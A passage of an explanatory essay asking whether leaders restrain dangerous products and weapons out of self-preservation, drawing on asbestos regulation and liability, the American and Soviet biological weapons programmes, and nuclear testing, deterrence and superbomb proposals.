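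In March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, or white asbestos, the only type still in significant commercial use. Imports of raw fibre had to stop that May. Chlorine makers, the only American industry still buying the fibre, used it in their production equipment. Most of the plants using it must stop by 2029 and the rest by 2036. One use of asbestos gaskets, in disposing of nuclear material, may continue until 2037.

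In June 2025 the Trump administration told the court it would reconsider the rule, but it dropped the plan within weeks, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump administration backs off asbestos rule repeal*. Chemical companies continued to argue that the ban was too strict, while a union and several health groups argued that it was too weak. On 19 November 2026 the same court that had struck down the 1989 ban dismissed all their challenges. Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, wrote that none of them had shown standing, the concrete injury that gives a party the right to sue. The ban remains in force, but the judges never considered whether the EPA was right. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, points out that asbestos already in old buildings is still unregulated.

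The chemical industry had little left to defend. In May 2026, an industry coalition withdrew one of its claims in an asbestos lawsuit because the affected companies were already complying, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chemical Industry Coalition Drops One Claim in Asbestos Lawsuit* (2026).

### Who still produces asbestos

Flanagan put world production in 2025 at 960,000 tons, with 310,000 from Russia, 250,000 each from China and Kazakhstan, and 150,000 from Brazil. The Russian figure is almost certainly too low. Kazan-Allen (2026), in *A Peek behind Russia's Asbestos Curtain*, quotes an unnamed source who told her that newer data showed Russian output at its usual level. The previous year's summary, USGS (2025), put Russian output at 600,000 tons. If Russia produced that much again in 2025, the world total was about 1.25 million tons.

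Most of the fibre goes into cement pipes, roofing sheets and other building materials in Asia. Brazil exports asbestos even though its supreme court ruled in 2017 that mining, selling and using it were unconstitutional, and upheld that ruling in 2023. The state of Goiás, where the last mine operates, has given the mining company five years to stop, starting only when the company and the state agree on a plan to close the mine. They had not agreed on one by September 2025.

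### Does liability make companies careful?

Liability is outside pressure that works through positional self-preservation. A court can make an executive's company pay for other people's asbestosis, which threatens his position rather than his health. Most of the fall in American asbestos use came before any lasting ban, which is good evidence that liability can work, though dust limits and public alarm also contributed.

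The 1930s letters are evidence of the opposite effect. A company that has not yet exposed anyone can avoid lawsuits by being careful. Johns-Manville had already exposed thousands of people, so a public warning would have protected future workers but given those already exposed grounds to sue. Calhoun and Hiller conclude that, on purely economic grounds, hiding the problem as long as possible and then fighting every case would not be a bad strategy for managers in that position.

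The long delay further weakens liability as a deterrent. If a company expects to pay $100,000 in 40 years and can earn 5 per cent a year on its money, it needs to set aside only about $14,000 today. The executives who make the decision may never bear even that cost. By the 1980s, none of the senior people behind Johns-Manville's original concealment was alive to face the consequences.

Johns-Manville argued in Fischer's case that punishing the company was therefore pointless. Clifford's court disagreed and upheld an award of punitive damages, the extra sum a court imposes for outrageous conduct. It reasoned that a manufacturer who knows of a danger can add the expected compensation to the product's price and keep selling it. An innocent manufacturer cannot plan for claims it does not foresee, so without an extra penalty the guilty one would be better off. The court also thought the award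 would deter other companies, regardless of who now worked at Johns-Manville.

A liability insurer that understood the danger in 1935 might have demanded high premiums or cleaner factories, and Johns-Manville's managers would have faced the cost while they were still in charge. The company's insurers did not withdraw until 1976, when most of the exposure for which it would have to pay had already happened.

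## Biological weapons in the United States and the Soviet Union

The directors of asbestos companies could avoid the dust, but the owners of a biological weapon have less control over where it goes. Such a weapon is made of disease germs or toxins (poisons made by living things) that an army plans to spread among enemy soldiers, civilians, animals or crops. Between 1969 and 1971, the American government decided to give up germ weapons, and the Soviet government decided to start what became the largest biological weapons programme in history.

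Germ weapons can harm their owners in several ways. A contagious disease can spread from the enemy's people back to the attacker's. Wind can carry germs over the attacker's troops. In peacetime, germs can escape from a laboratory or test site and infect the owner's own citizens. The weapons are also cheap, so if a great power shows that they work, a poor country can copy them and threaten a rival whose aircraft and nuclear bombs it could not match.

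An army can reduce some of these dangers by vaccinating its own troops or by choosing a disease such as anthrax, which kills people who breathe in its spores but hardly ever spreads from person to person. Neither precaution stops other countries from copying the weapon.

### Nixon's review

The American programme began in 1942. By the late 1960s the army had stocks of seven germs and toxins, some meant to kill and others to make people too ill to fight. In April 1969 President Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review of the whole subject. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) collects many of the secret papers that followed.

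The reviewers doubted that the weapons were useful. In October the staff of the National Security Council, the president's committee on foreign and military policy, summarised the case, describing germs as unreliable and hard to confine to a target. They found no clear military purpose for lethal germs. They thought germs that only made people ill might help against a poor country that had no defences and could not hit back, but would be worthless for retaliation.

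Retaliation was the main argument for keeping the arsenal, and the council discussed it with Nixon on 18 November. *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014) reprints the minutes. Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, pointed out that a disease might take two weeks to appear and that retaliating might take another two. A president could retaliate with nuclear weapons without that delay. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted to keep the biological weapons, but even he said that the United States would have to answer a germ attack with massive conventional or nuclear force.

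Wheeler also argued that agents and delivery systems cost only $7 million a year, less than 0.01 per cent of the defence budget, and that a closed factory would take two to three years to reopen. But he admitted that the chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones, which Nixon meant to keep. Every other agency preferred to limit the programme to defensive research.

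On 25 November Nixon announced that the United States would renounce all biological warfare and dispose of its stocks. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* put the decision into effect. The memorandum still allowed research into offensive uses of germs where scientists needed such research to design defences.

### Epidemics, cheap copies and dead sheep

Nixon said in public that biological weapons "may produce global epidemics and impair the health of future generations". This sounds like self-preservation, since an American president could catch an epidemic disease like anyone else. DuBridge had told the council that scientists were unsure how germ weapons would spread and whether they would cause epidemics. Nixon had also read *The Andromeda Strain*, a thriller about a deadly organism from space. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, said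 the book made a big impression on Nixon.

Jonathan Tucker, a specialist in biological weapons, rejects the official explanation in Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* (2000). None of the germs in the American arsenal spread from person to person, so they could not have started a global plague. Years of field trials had also shown that they behaved fairly predictably. Nixon may not have known this, since he opened the council meeting by calling germ and chemical warfare a subject "about which we have little real knowledge". But his military advisers knew, and a president afraid of a plague could have given up only the contagious diseases.

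Fear that others would copy a cheap weapon is a more convincing motive. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, visited the army's laboratories at Fort Detrick in 1963, where a colonel told him that anthrax would cost less than nuclear weapons. In the Statecraft interview *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, Meselson recalls seeing at once that this was a reason to stop the work, because the United States gained from keeping weapons of mass destruction too expensive for almost anyone else. He knew Kissinger well from Harvard and sent him papers making this argument.

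Its influence on Nixon is harder to judge. Meselson told John Rezek of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the review rested on two points: the United States had more reliable weapons for every major purpose, and it could not stop other countries from acquiring germ weapons while it was developing its own. But the October summary does not use the second point to argue for renunciation, and neither do the pros and cons on germ weapons that Kissinger sent Nixon before the November meeting. Both papers rely mainly on the weapons' poor military value, the nuclear deterrent and the political disadvantages of keeping germ weapons.

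Biological weapons had become harder to defend politically since March 1968, when nerve gas from an army test at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah drifted off the site and killed about 3,000 sheep. Nerve gas is a chemical weapon, but the public and Congress tended to treat chemical and biological weapons as one subject. Critics were also attacking the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Laird had asked for the review partly because he expected more criticism. At the November meeting he complained that people who opposed biological weapons went on to oppose chemical ones, and he wanted to separate the two. Giving up biological weapons, which the generals valued less, could help protect the chemical weapons program.

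Congress also restricted the transport, open-air testing, procurement and disposal of biological agents, in a law listed in the *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970). The law took effect on 19 November 1969, the day after the council meeting and six days before Nixon's announcement. It would have made the programme harder to run, but it did not require the army to close it or destroy its stocks.

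Nixon had still not decided about toxins. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the option of using them. As a compromise, Kissinger suggested letting the army have toxins that chemists made but not those from living organisms. In February 1970 Nixon renounced all of them. According to Meselson, Kissinger later told him that the only part of his paper on toxins that had mattered to the president was a section on "The Authority and Credibility of the President". There Meselson quoted a question from a newspaper editorial about how Nixon could renounce nerve gas only to accept botulism. If Kissinger's account is right, Nixon was protecting his own standing, though the threat to it came from public opinion.

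### Was it unaided restraint?

Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons in August 1969, but Nixon made his decision more than two years before any treaty banned them, and he did not wait for the Soviet Union to do the same. Protest explains why the review began when it did and why Nixon handled publicity so carefully. It doesn't fully explain the result, because he could have satisfied many critics by ending open-air tests or giving up only the lethal germs.

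The decision still does not qualify as restraint purely out of self-preservation. The minutes do not record anyone mentioning danger to himself or his family. The October summary warned that a secret germ attack could kill a large part of the American population and that little could be done to prevent it, but the staff did not suggest that American restraint would make such an attack less likely. Officials were protecting the country's interests and the administration's reputation. They also gave up very little, because they had nuclear weapons, a far more powerful substitute.

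The surviving papers are unusually full, but they don't establish what Nixon privately thought, and neither he nor Kissinger mentions the decision in his memoirs. The restraint was also incomplete. The army destroyed its stocks, but Senate investigators found in 1975 that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had secretly kept a small collection of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax.

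### The Soviet decision

Soviet leaders had most of the same reasons to stop. They had nuclear weapons, and their own people could catch the diseases. They would also have used their germ weapons closer to home. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, found no evidence for reports that Soviet long-range missiles could carry germs. The bombers and bombs the military had developed to deliver them could reach no part of the United States except Alaska, so the targets would have been in Europe and China, on the same landmass as Moscow.

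The Soviet programme began in 1928. Leitenberg writes that the Communist Party's Central Committee, under Leonid Brezhnev, approved its massive expansion at the end of 1971. On 10 April 1972 the Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production, stockpiling and transfer of these weapons. American and Soviet negotiators had removed a ban on research and a system of on-site inspection from the British draft, so a government could sign the treaty and break it with little risk that inspectors would find out.

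Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, which the government presented as a civilian drug and vaccine business. According to the University of Maryland's CISSM, a centre for security studies, it managed a secret programme to genetically engineer disease germs. Biopreparat worked alongside the defence, health and agriculture ministries, and together they had 40 to 50 research and production sites. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of the standard history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, puts the programme's staff at 65,000.

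The Soviet papers on the decision are still secret, so its motives are less certain than Nixon's. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, stresses the ambitions of Soviet biologists, whose science had fallen far behind the West's. They wanted money and permission to work on genetic engineering, and got both by "playing the military card", telling the leadership what the new methods could do for weapons. Leitenberg likewise says that a small group of senior scientists, along with General Staff officers and the officials who ran the arms industry, kept the programme going. All of them would have lost budgets and rank if the leadership had chosen restraint.

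Many participants later said they had believed the Americans were cheating. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's first deputy director, took this for granted until he toured former American weapons sites in December 1991 and found no programme there. The Americans had encouraged the belief. From 1965 the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological weapons. After Nixon's announcement they continued to send messages through a double agent, until mid-1971, that the United States had a secret germ programme.

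Leitenberg and Zilinskas suggested that these lies "may have led to the massive expansion" of the Soviet anthrax programme, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of the same book, describes a milder effect, in which the false messages may have reinforced what Soviet officials already believed. Leitenberg was more sceptical in a 2014 paper, concluding after interviews with former officials and scientists that the deception did not cause the decision to break the treaty. The Central Committee papers he obtained never mention the deception, although they date only from 1986 onwards.

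These findings are compatible if suspicion made it easier to justify a programme that scientists and officers wanted anyway. Soviet spies never found a secret American weapons site, and nobody in Moscow seems to have treated that as a reason to stop. The CIA's hidden stocks cannot explain the Soviet expansion, because they became public four years after the Central Committee approved it.

### Accidents

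Leaders in Moscow had an early warning in 1937, when Abram Berlin, deputy director of a military institute outside the city, unknowingly caught plague during a vaccine experiment. He travelled into Moscow to report on his progress and infected two other people. All three died. Zilinskas writes that Kremlin officials concluded that the institute had endangered the capital's population. They moved it to an island in a lake about 350 kilometres away, where the work continued. This is the nearest thing in the Soviet record to leaders reacting to a danger close to them, and their response moved the danger closer to other people.

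The next known outbreak began in the summer of 1971, a few months before the Central Committee approved the expansion. A young scientist on a research ship in the Aral Sea fell ill with smallpox after the ship passed near Vozrozhdeniye Island, the military's open-air test site. She carried the disease home to the port of Aralsk. Ten people caught it, and the three who had never been vaccinated, a woman and two small children, died. The authorities closed off the town and vaccinated almost 50,000 people.

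Pyotr Burgasov, a general who was then a senior health official, said thirty years later that a smallpox test on the island had caused the infection aboard the ship. Some other specialists think the scientist may have caught the disease in one of the ports she visited. But if Burgasov was right, the Soviet leadership chose to build more biological weapons just after seeing one infect its own citizens. Burgasov recalled telephoning Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, about the test, so at least one member of the elite knew of it.

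The deadliest accident happened on 2 April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten contaminated meat, and for years Meselson thought the story plausible. In 1992 and 1993 he took a team to the city to check it.

The KGB had removed the hospital records, so the team visited graves and interviewed survivors and the families of the dead. They mapped where each victim had been during the day in early April. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip that ran about 4 kilometres from the weapons laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Farther along the same line, sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in villages up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown from the laboratory along this line on 2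 April. Tainted meat would not have caused deaths in this pattern. Two local pathologists had also kept tissue from the dead, which showed that they had inhaled the spores.

Boris Yeltsin, the future Russian president, was the region's Communist Party chief in 1979 and lived in Sverdlovsk. The spores drifted south, away from the centre, but he was far closer to them than anyone in the Kremlin. In a 1992 newspaper interview, Yeltsin said that he had gone to Andropov about the weapons work, and that Andropov had telephoned the defence minister and ordered the plant to close. He said he later found out that the military had moved the work to another region. Yeltsin had reason to present himself well, and he did not say that he had feared for his own life. If his account is accurate, it is the best example in either country of an exposed official who tried to stop the danger. The Soviet government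 did move anthrax production to Stepnogorsk, a remote town in Kazakhstan, where Alibek took charge of the new plant.

The deaths of individual laboratory workers changed even less. In 1988 Nikolai Ustinov, a scientist at Biopreparat's virus institute in Siberia, accidentally pricked himself while working with Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, and died about two weeks later. According to Alibek, the programme went on to use the strain that had killed him. Between 1951 and 1964, three people at Fort Detrick died of infections from their work, but the American programme also continued, until Nixon ended it for other reasons.

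### What protected the leaders

The leaders who could have stopped the Soviet programme lived far from it. After 1937 the most dangerous work took place on islands, in closed military compounds and in distant towns, so an accident was likely to kill technicians, soldiers or people living nearby. Vaccines also offered protection, and at Aralsk all seven people who had received the smallpox vaccine survived. But Soviet scientists were also trying to create germs that could overcome vaccines and antibiotics. If one of those had escaped, even well-vaccinated leaders would have been exposed.

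Secrecy hid the risk. The government could not openly warn the people of Sverdlovsk without admitting that it had broken the treaty, and doctors there at first did not know what they were treating. Even the top leaders were not fully informed because, Leitenberg writes, military officials habitually lied to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. The officers and scientists who understood the danger best depended on the programme for their careers, so a worried minister would have had to find the truth without their help and then overrule them.

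The United States also had secrecy and its own weapons scientists, but it had critics outside the programme. Reporters and members of Congress could ask about dead sheep, and Meselson could take his argument to Kissinger. Just as important, American generals did not fight hard for germ weapons. Meselson recalls that Fort Detrick had great trouble getting any of the armed services to want them. In the Soviet Union, a citizen who asked about deaths in Sverdlovsk risked a visit from the KGB, and the programme's supporters held more powerful positions than their American counterparts.

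### Defectors and the Soviet collapse

Western governments had suspected for years that the Soviet Union was breaking the convention, but they had little proof until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme. In March 1990 Britain and the United States asked the Soviet government to end it. Over the following year and a half, President George Bush, Margaret Thatcher and their officials raised the matter with Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times.

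Gorbachev denied the programme existed, but Leitenberg concludes from Politburo papers that he certainly knew about it. Soviet leaders had been discussing it since 1986 under the label "Special Problems". They had considered destroying the stocks while keeping the ability to make more, and destruction apparently began only in late 1989. History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) describes internal documents in which the leaders debated how to maintain the cover-up.

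Gorbachev had made large cuts in nuclear and conventional weapons against the wishes of his defence ministry, but he failed to restrain the biological weapons programme. By 1990 he was facing food shortages, revolts in the Soviet republics and a challenge from Yeltsin, and he had begun to rely on hardliners in the Kremlin. He may have judged that another fight with the military was too risky. If so, fear of losing office worked against restraint. Some of those hardliners still tried to overthrow him in August 1991.

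The Soviet Union dissolved that December. In early 1992 the United States pressed Yeltsin, by then president of Russia, into admitting publicly that the country had run an offensive programme in violation of the convention. He ordered an end to it and promised to dismiss the officers in charge, but they stayed in their posts. In September, after more defections, the British and American governments said the work was continuing. Russia then agreed to let them visit its military laboratories, but its negotiators dragged out the talks on arranging the visits until the talks broke down in 1996, and Yeltsin lost interest.

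Alibek, who had been near the top of Biopreparat, moved to the United States in 1992 and gave the Americans an account of the organisation. By then it was shrinking because the new Russian state had little money to pay its staff. American and European aid helped its institutes, and those of the agriculture ministry, switch to civilian research. Leitenberg reports that foreign visitors were able to confirm the change. Exposure, foreign pressure and lack of money ended the civilian part of the programme, which none of the accidents had done in more than fifty years.

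### Russia's military laboratories

The military part of the Soviet programme may never have ended. Three of the defence ministry's biological laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014. He and Zilinskas had called the position "ambiguous and unsatisfactory", since nobody abroad knew what went on inside them. Under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials went back to saying that the programme had been purely defensive. In 2012 Putin listed "genetic" weapons among those Russia should develop, without explaining what he meant.

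For years the US State Department said in its annual arms control reports only that it could not tell whether Russia had met its obligations. In 2021 it stated that Russia has an offensive biological weapons programme and is violating the convention, and it repeated this in 2024. That October the Washington Post published satellite photographs of large new laboratory buildings at Sergiev Posad, one of the three closed sites. The buildings could be for defensive research, as Russia maintains, and the State Department has not published the evidence for its conclusion.

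Russia accuses the United States of running biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, which the Americans deny. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate to check such claims. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection agreement, but the United States rejected it in July 2001. Wampler notes that the Bush administration doubted the agreement would catch cheats and worried that it would expose American companies' secrets and US defensive research.

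## Nuclear weapons

No other weapon has threatened heads of state as directly as nuclear weapons, because a nuclear war could destroy the cities where they and their families live. Soviet leaders could move their germ laboratories away from Moscow, but the city would remain within range of American bombers and missiles.

The first atomic bombs worked by fission, the splitting of heavy atoms such as uranium. The one that destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945 had the force of about 15 kilotons (thousand tons) of TNT. Hydrogen bombs use a fission explosion to set off fusion, the joining of light atoms, and can have the force of many megatons (millions of tons). Leaders can refrain from using such weapons, testing them, making them larger or owning them, and fear for their own lives has influenced some of these decisions more than others.

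### Why nobody has used them since 1945

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. A country hides some of its nuclear weapons where a surprise attack cannot destroy them, such as in submarines. A rival's leaders then know that if they strike first, the surviving weapons will destroy their own country and probably kill them, so they don't strike. If deterrence works this way, it is a clear case of leaders holding back to save their own lives.

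In August 1945, when nobody could retaliate, the United States dropped two atomic bombs in three days, which fits the theory that elites hold back only to protect themselves. But on 10 August, the day after the second bomb, President Truman ordered the military to drop no more without his permission. According to a cabinet member's diary, he said that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. Japan had just offered to surrender, so he had little to lose by giving the order, but he can't have given it out of fear for his own life.

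The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that deterrence alone cannot explain why nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945. American leaders did not use them in Korea, in Vietnam or against Iraq in 1991, although none of those enemies had any. Tannenwald found that officials increasingly regarded nuclear weapons as morally unacceptable, and that even those who disagreed felt bound by other people's revulsion. In 1953, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles complained about the taboo and wanted to get rid of it.

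Other factors could also explain why the United States didn't use nuclear weapons in each war. In Korea and Vietnam, the Soviet Union might have joined in, and good targets were scarce. Deterrence is a weaker explanation in Iraq, which had no nuclear-armed protector likely to fight for it, but the United States was winning easily there without nuclear weapons. The taboo still explains Dulles's complaint better than deterrence does. But it works through conscience and fear of public disgust, not through leaders' fear for their lives.

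Deterrence is more convincing between nuclear powers, but the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 shows its limits. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba, and President Kennedy responded with a naval blockade. Kennedy later put the chance of war at between one in three and even. He also agreed with his brother Robert that Congress would have impeached him if he had done nothing, so fear of losing office pushed him towards the danger. Kennedy and Khrushchev compromised, surely in large part because they dreaded nuclear war. But Cuba's leader, Fidel Castro, urged Khrushchev to launch a nuclear strike if the Americans invaded the island, and said decades later that he had known Cuba would be destroyed.

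Deterrence also depends on people far below the leaders. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. By several accounts, its captain thought war had begun and wanted to fire, until another senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, dissuaded him. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. In both incidents, fear of an attack was a reason to fire quickly.

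Fear of retaliation is hard to classify as outside pressure. Leaders fear the weapon itself, not a law, a lawsuit or a boycott. But the danger comes from a rival who built an arsenal to frighten them, and it would disappear if the rival disarmed. The threat has the same role as the fine in the example of the ten chemical companies. Deterrence is therefore good evidence that fear of death can restrain leaders, but this restraint depends on a rival's threat.

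An attacker could also suffer even if no one retaliated. In 1983 scientists calculated that smoke from burning cities might block sunlight and ruin harvests across much of the world, an effect they called nuclear winter. A leader who held back for that reason alone would have shown restraint without a threat of retaliation, but no known decision in a crisis depended on fear of nuclear winter.

### Fallout and the Partial Test Ban

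Nuclear tests exposed leaders to danger even without an enemy attack, because the explosions create radioactive particles, known as fallout. If the fireball touches the ground, it sucks up soil, and contaminated dust falls nearby within hours or days. Large explosions also lift fine particles into the stratosphere, where they can travel around the world for years before falling, mostly in rain.

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected about 6 megatons and got 15. *An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein, 2021), a history of the largest bombs, notes that the unexpected fallout forced the evacuation of inhabited atolls downwind. The fallout also reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 crew became ill, and one died that September.

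Parents elsewhere worried most about strontium-90, which takes about 29 years to lose half its radioactivity. It fell on pasture, cows passed it into their milk, and children built it into their bones and teeth because the body treats it like calcium. In 1958 scientists and volunteers in St. Louis began collecting children's baby teeth, eventually gathering about 320,000. A tooth takes up strontium as it forms, so the researchers could compare children by year of birth. Their first results, in 1961, showed that strontium-90 had risen steadily through the 1950s. Later results showed that children born in 1963 had about 50 times as much in their teeth as children born before large-scale testing.

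President Kennedy understood that fallout from nuclear tests reached the White House, where he lived with his two small children, but in 1962 he approved more than 30 nuclear explosions over the Pacific. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, recalled telling him that rain washed fallout from the sky. When Kennedy asked whether it was in the rain outside the window, Wiesner said yes, and Kennedy stared out in silence for several minutes.

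Kennedy resumed American nuclear testing because the Soviet Union had resumed its own. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had voluntarily stopped testing in 1958, after years of protests by scientists and the public. Khrushchev ended that moratorium in August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. Fallout crossed borders, so cancelling American tests would not have kept strontium from Soviet tests out of American milk.

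In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Kennedy had told Americans on television that he worried about children and grandchildren "with cancer in their bones". He probably meant it, but protesters had been using the same argument for years. In November 1961 tens of thousands of American women had demonstrated against the arms race and the contamination of milk by fallout. The Cuban crisis had also given both sides a reason to reduce tension, and Kennedy hoped to slow the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries. Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, told Congress that the Soviet Union led only in the largest bombs, which the United States did not need. Concern for health was therefore one motive among several, and leaders acted on it only after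 long public pressure.

They also had a substitute in underground testing, which let both sides keep developing weapons. The United States exploded more bombs after the treaty than before it, and roughly three-quarters of all nuclear tests have been underground. The treaty removed most of the danger to the leaders' own families without ending the arms race. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. France tested in Polynesia, on the far side of the world from Paris.

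### Why the Soviet Union halved Tsar Bomba

On 10 July 1961 Khrushchev told his nuclear scientists that tests would resume that autumn. Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, argued that the tests were unnecessary, and Khrushchev angrily told him to leave politics to others. Sakharov then led the design of a 100-megaton bomb, later known as Tsar Bomba.

In the full design, fusion would have released fast neutrons that split atoms in a layer of ordinary uranium. This last step would have supplied about half the energy and nearly all the fallout. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Big Ivan, The Tsar Bomba (“King of Bombs”)*, the full version would have increased the world's total fallout from fission by a quarter. Sakharov had the uranium replaced with lead, which does not split. On 30 October a bomber dropped the modified weapon over the Arctic island of Novaya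 Zemlya. Even with this change, the 50-megaton explosion was the largest people have ever caused.

Sakharov and Khrushchev had different reasons for the change. Sakharov was uneasy about fallout. In 1958 he had calculated that each megaton, even from a bomb with little fission, would cause about 6,600 early deaths worldwide over 8,000 years, because neutrons would turn some of the air's nitrogen into radioactive carbon that people would absorb. At that rate, 100 megatons would cause about 660,000 early deaths. Khrushchev told a Communist Party congress that a full-size explosion was "likely to break our own windows". The Nuclear Museum adds that the aircraft would not have had time to reach a safe distance.

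The timing makes this a serious candidate for restraint without outside pressure. Sakharov had chosen the smaller version by mid-August, before the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing and more than two months before the United Nations appealed to it not to explode the bomb. Protest against this test therefore cannot explain the choice, although people had objected to fallout in general for years.

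The evidence that they acted out of self-preservation is much weaker. Sakharov was thinking of strangers, most of them not yet born. Khrushchev's remark about windows was a boast that drew stormy applause. The problem was real, since even the 50-megaton blast broke some windows 900 kilometres away, but Moscow is more than 2,000 kilometres from the test site and his life wasn't at risk from the blast. Some of the fallout would have come down on the Soviet Union, including its leaders and scientists, yet neither man is known to have given his own safety as a reason. They showed restraint under little outside pressure, but they did so out of conscience and practical caution.

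The Soviets also lost very little by halving the bomb's yield, because the smaller test still proved the design and set the record that Khrushchev wanted. Sakharov hoped that such a record would make further atmospheric tests unnecessary. His position gave him reason to continue the work, and he joked that if the team failed to build the bomb, its members would be sent to build railways. After the test he proposed a giant nuclear torpedo. His moral views were still developing. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that, by his own account, questions about the morality of nuclear weapons had not arisen in the early Cold War.

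An earlier Soviet bomb is a closer example of restraint out of fear of a weapon's effects. In 1956 engineers had a bomb of perhaps 20 to 30 megatons ready to test, but officials postponed the test because they could not predict how far the blast and fallout would spread. The project's champion died that December, and in 1958 the government ordered the bomb dismantled. By then Soviet scientists had a better design. Wellerstein describes the officials' uncertainty but does not say they feared for themselves.

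### Teller's 10-gigaton bomb

In July 1954 Edward Teller, one of the inventors of the American hydrogen bomb, told a government advisory committee about two designs from his laboratory at Livermore, California. The first, Gnomon, would yield 1,000 megatons and set off the second, Sundial, which would yield 10,000 megatons, about 670,000 times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. A 1963 study estimated that a weapon of that size, exploded 45 kilometres up, could start fires across an area the size of France.

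The committee was shocked. One member said that the weapon "would contaminate the Earth", which would have endangered the members themselves. Another, the physicist I. I. Rabi, suspected an advertising stunt. Much of the record remains secret, so the members may have said more about their fears. Despite the committee's alarm, Livermore continued to study Gnomon for several years and planned to test a prototype in 1956, though the test never took place.

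In 1958 the Air Force asked about bombs of 100 to 1,000 megatons. Its staff concluded that the largest might be feasible but not desirable, because lethal radioactivity could spread beyond the enemy's territory and a test might be impractical. This is the closest the American record comes to a self-protective argument. In April 1959 the generals postponed taking a position rather than reject the idea.

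After a member of the Atomic Energy Commission complained to President Eisenhower in 1957, officials advised against a proposed 60-megaton bomb, mainly because they expected bad publicity. The Air Force still wanted to test it, but Eisenhower's limit on the total yield of the 1958 tests ruled that out.

Very large bombs were also inefficient. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows only with the cube root of its yield. By Wellerstein's figures, a 10-megaton bomb does moderate damage out to 15 kilometres, and a 100-megaton bomb out to 33. The larger bomb therefore damages about 3,400 square kilometres, while ten of the smaller ones could damage about 7,000. The smaller bombs are also much easier to fit on bombers and missiles.

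American interest in superbombs revived after Tsar Bomba. In March 1963 McNamara formally asked for the most powerful bomb that a B-52 could carry. The Atomic Energy Commission warned that the country could not have both superbombs and the test ban treaty, since an explosion that large could not be contained underground, and Kennedy chose the treaty.

Nobody built Sundial, a proposed 10,000-megaton bomb, but the available papers don't show that its opponents feared for their own lives. They could use large numbers of smaller bombs instead. In 1960 the American stockpile reached about 20,000 megatons, twice Sundial's yield.

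### Reagan and *The Day After*

Reagan is the best-known example of a president whose dread of nuclear war supposedly changed his policy. On 10 October 1983 he watched an advance copy of *The Day After*, a television film in which a nuclear war destroys Lawrence, Kansas. He wrote that day that it "left me greatly depressed" (*Diary Entry*, 1983), but he took it as a reason to do everything possible "to have a deterrent" and to prevent nuclear war.

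On 18 November Reagan called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and planned to use it to argue that "we must keep on doing what we're doing". The technology site Gizmodo concludes that he thought it vindicated his tough policy. About 100 million Americans watched it on 20 November, according to the notes published with Reagan's diary. Three days later the first new American nuclear missiles arrived in West Germany, as planned, and the Soviet Union walked out of arms talks.

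The same diary entry has better evidence that fear affected Reagan. That day the defence secretary and the most senior American general briefed him on the country's plans for a nuclear attack, and he called it "a most sobering experience". He also thought the Soviets were "paranoid about being attacked" and wanted to tell them that nobody in America intended to attack them. He had requested the work on those plans in October 1981, so his concern predated the film.

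In January 1984 Reagan gave a more conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union, and in 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. According to a popular story, Reagan sent the film's director a telegram crediting the film with a part in the agreement, but the director later called the telegram a myth. Other causes may have contributed in the four years between the film and the treaty. A large protest movement had demanded a freeze on nuclear weapons, Reagan had faced an election, and Gorbachev had come to power in 1985 wanting to cut military spending.

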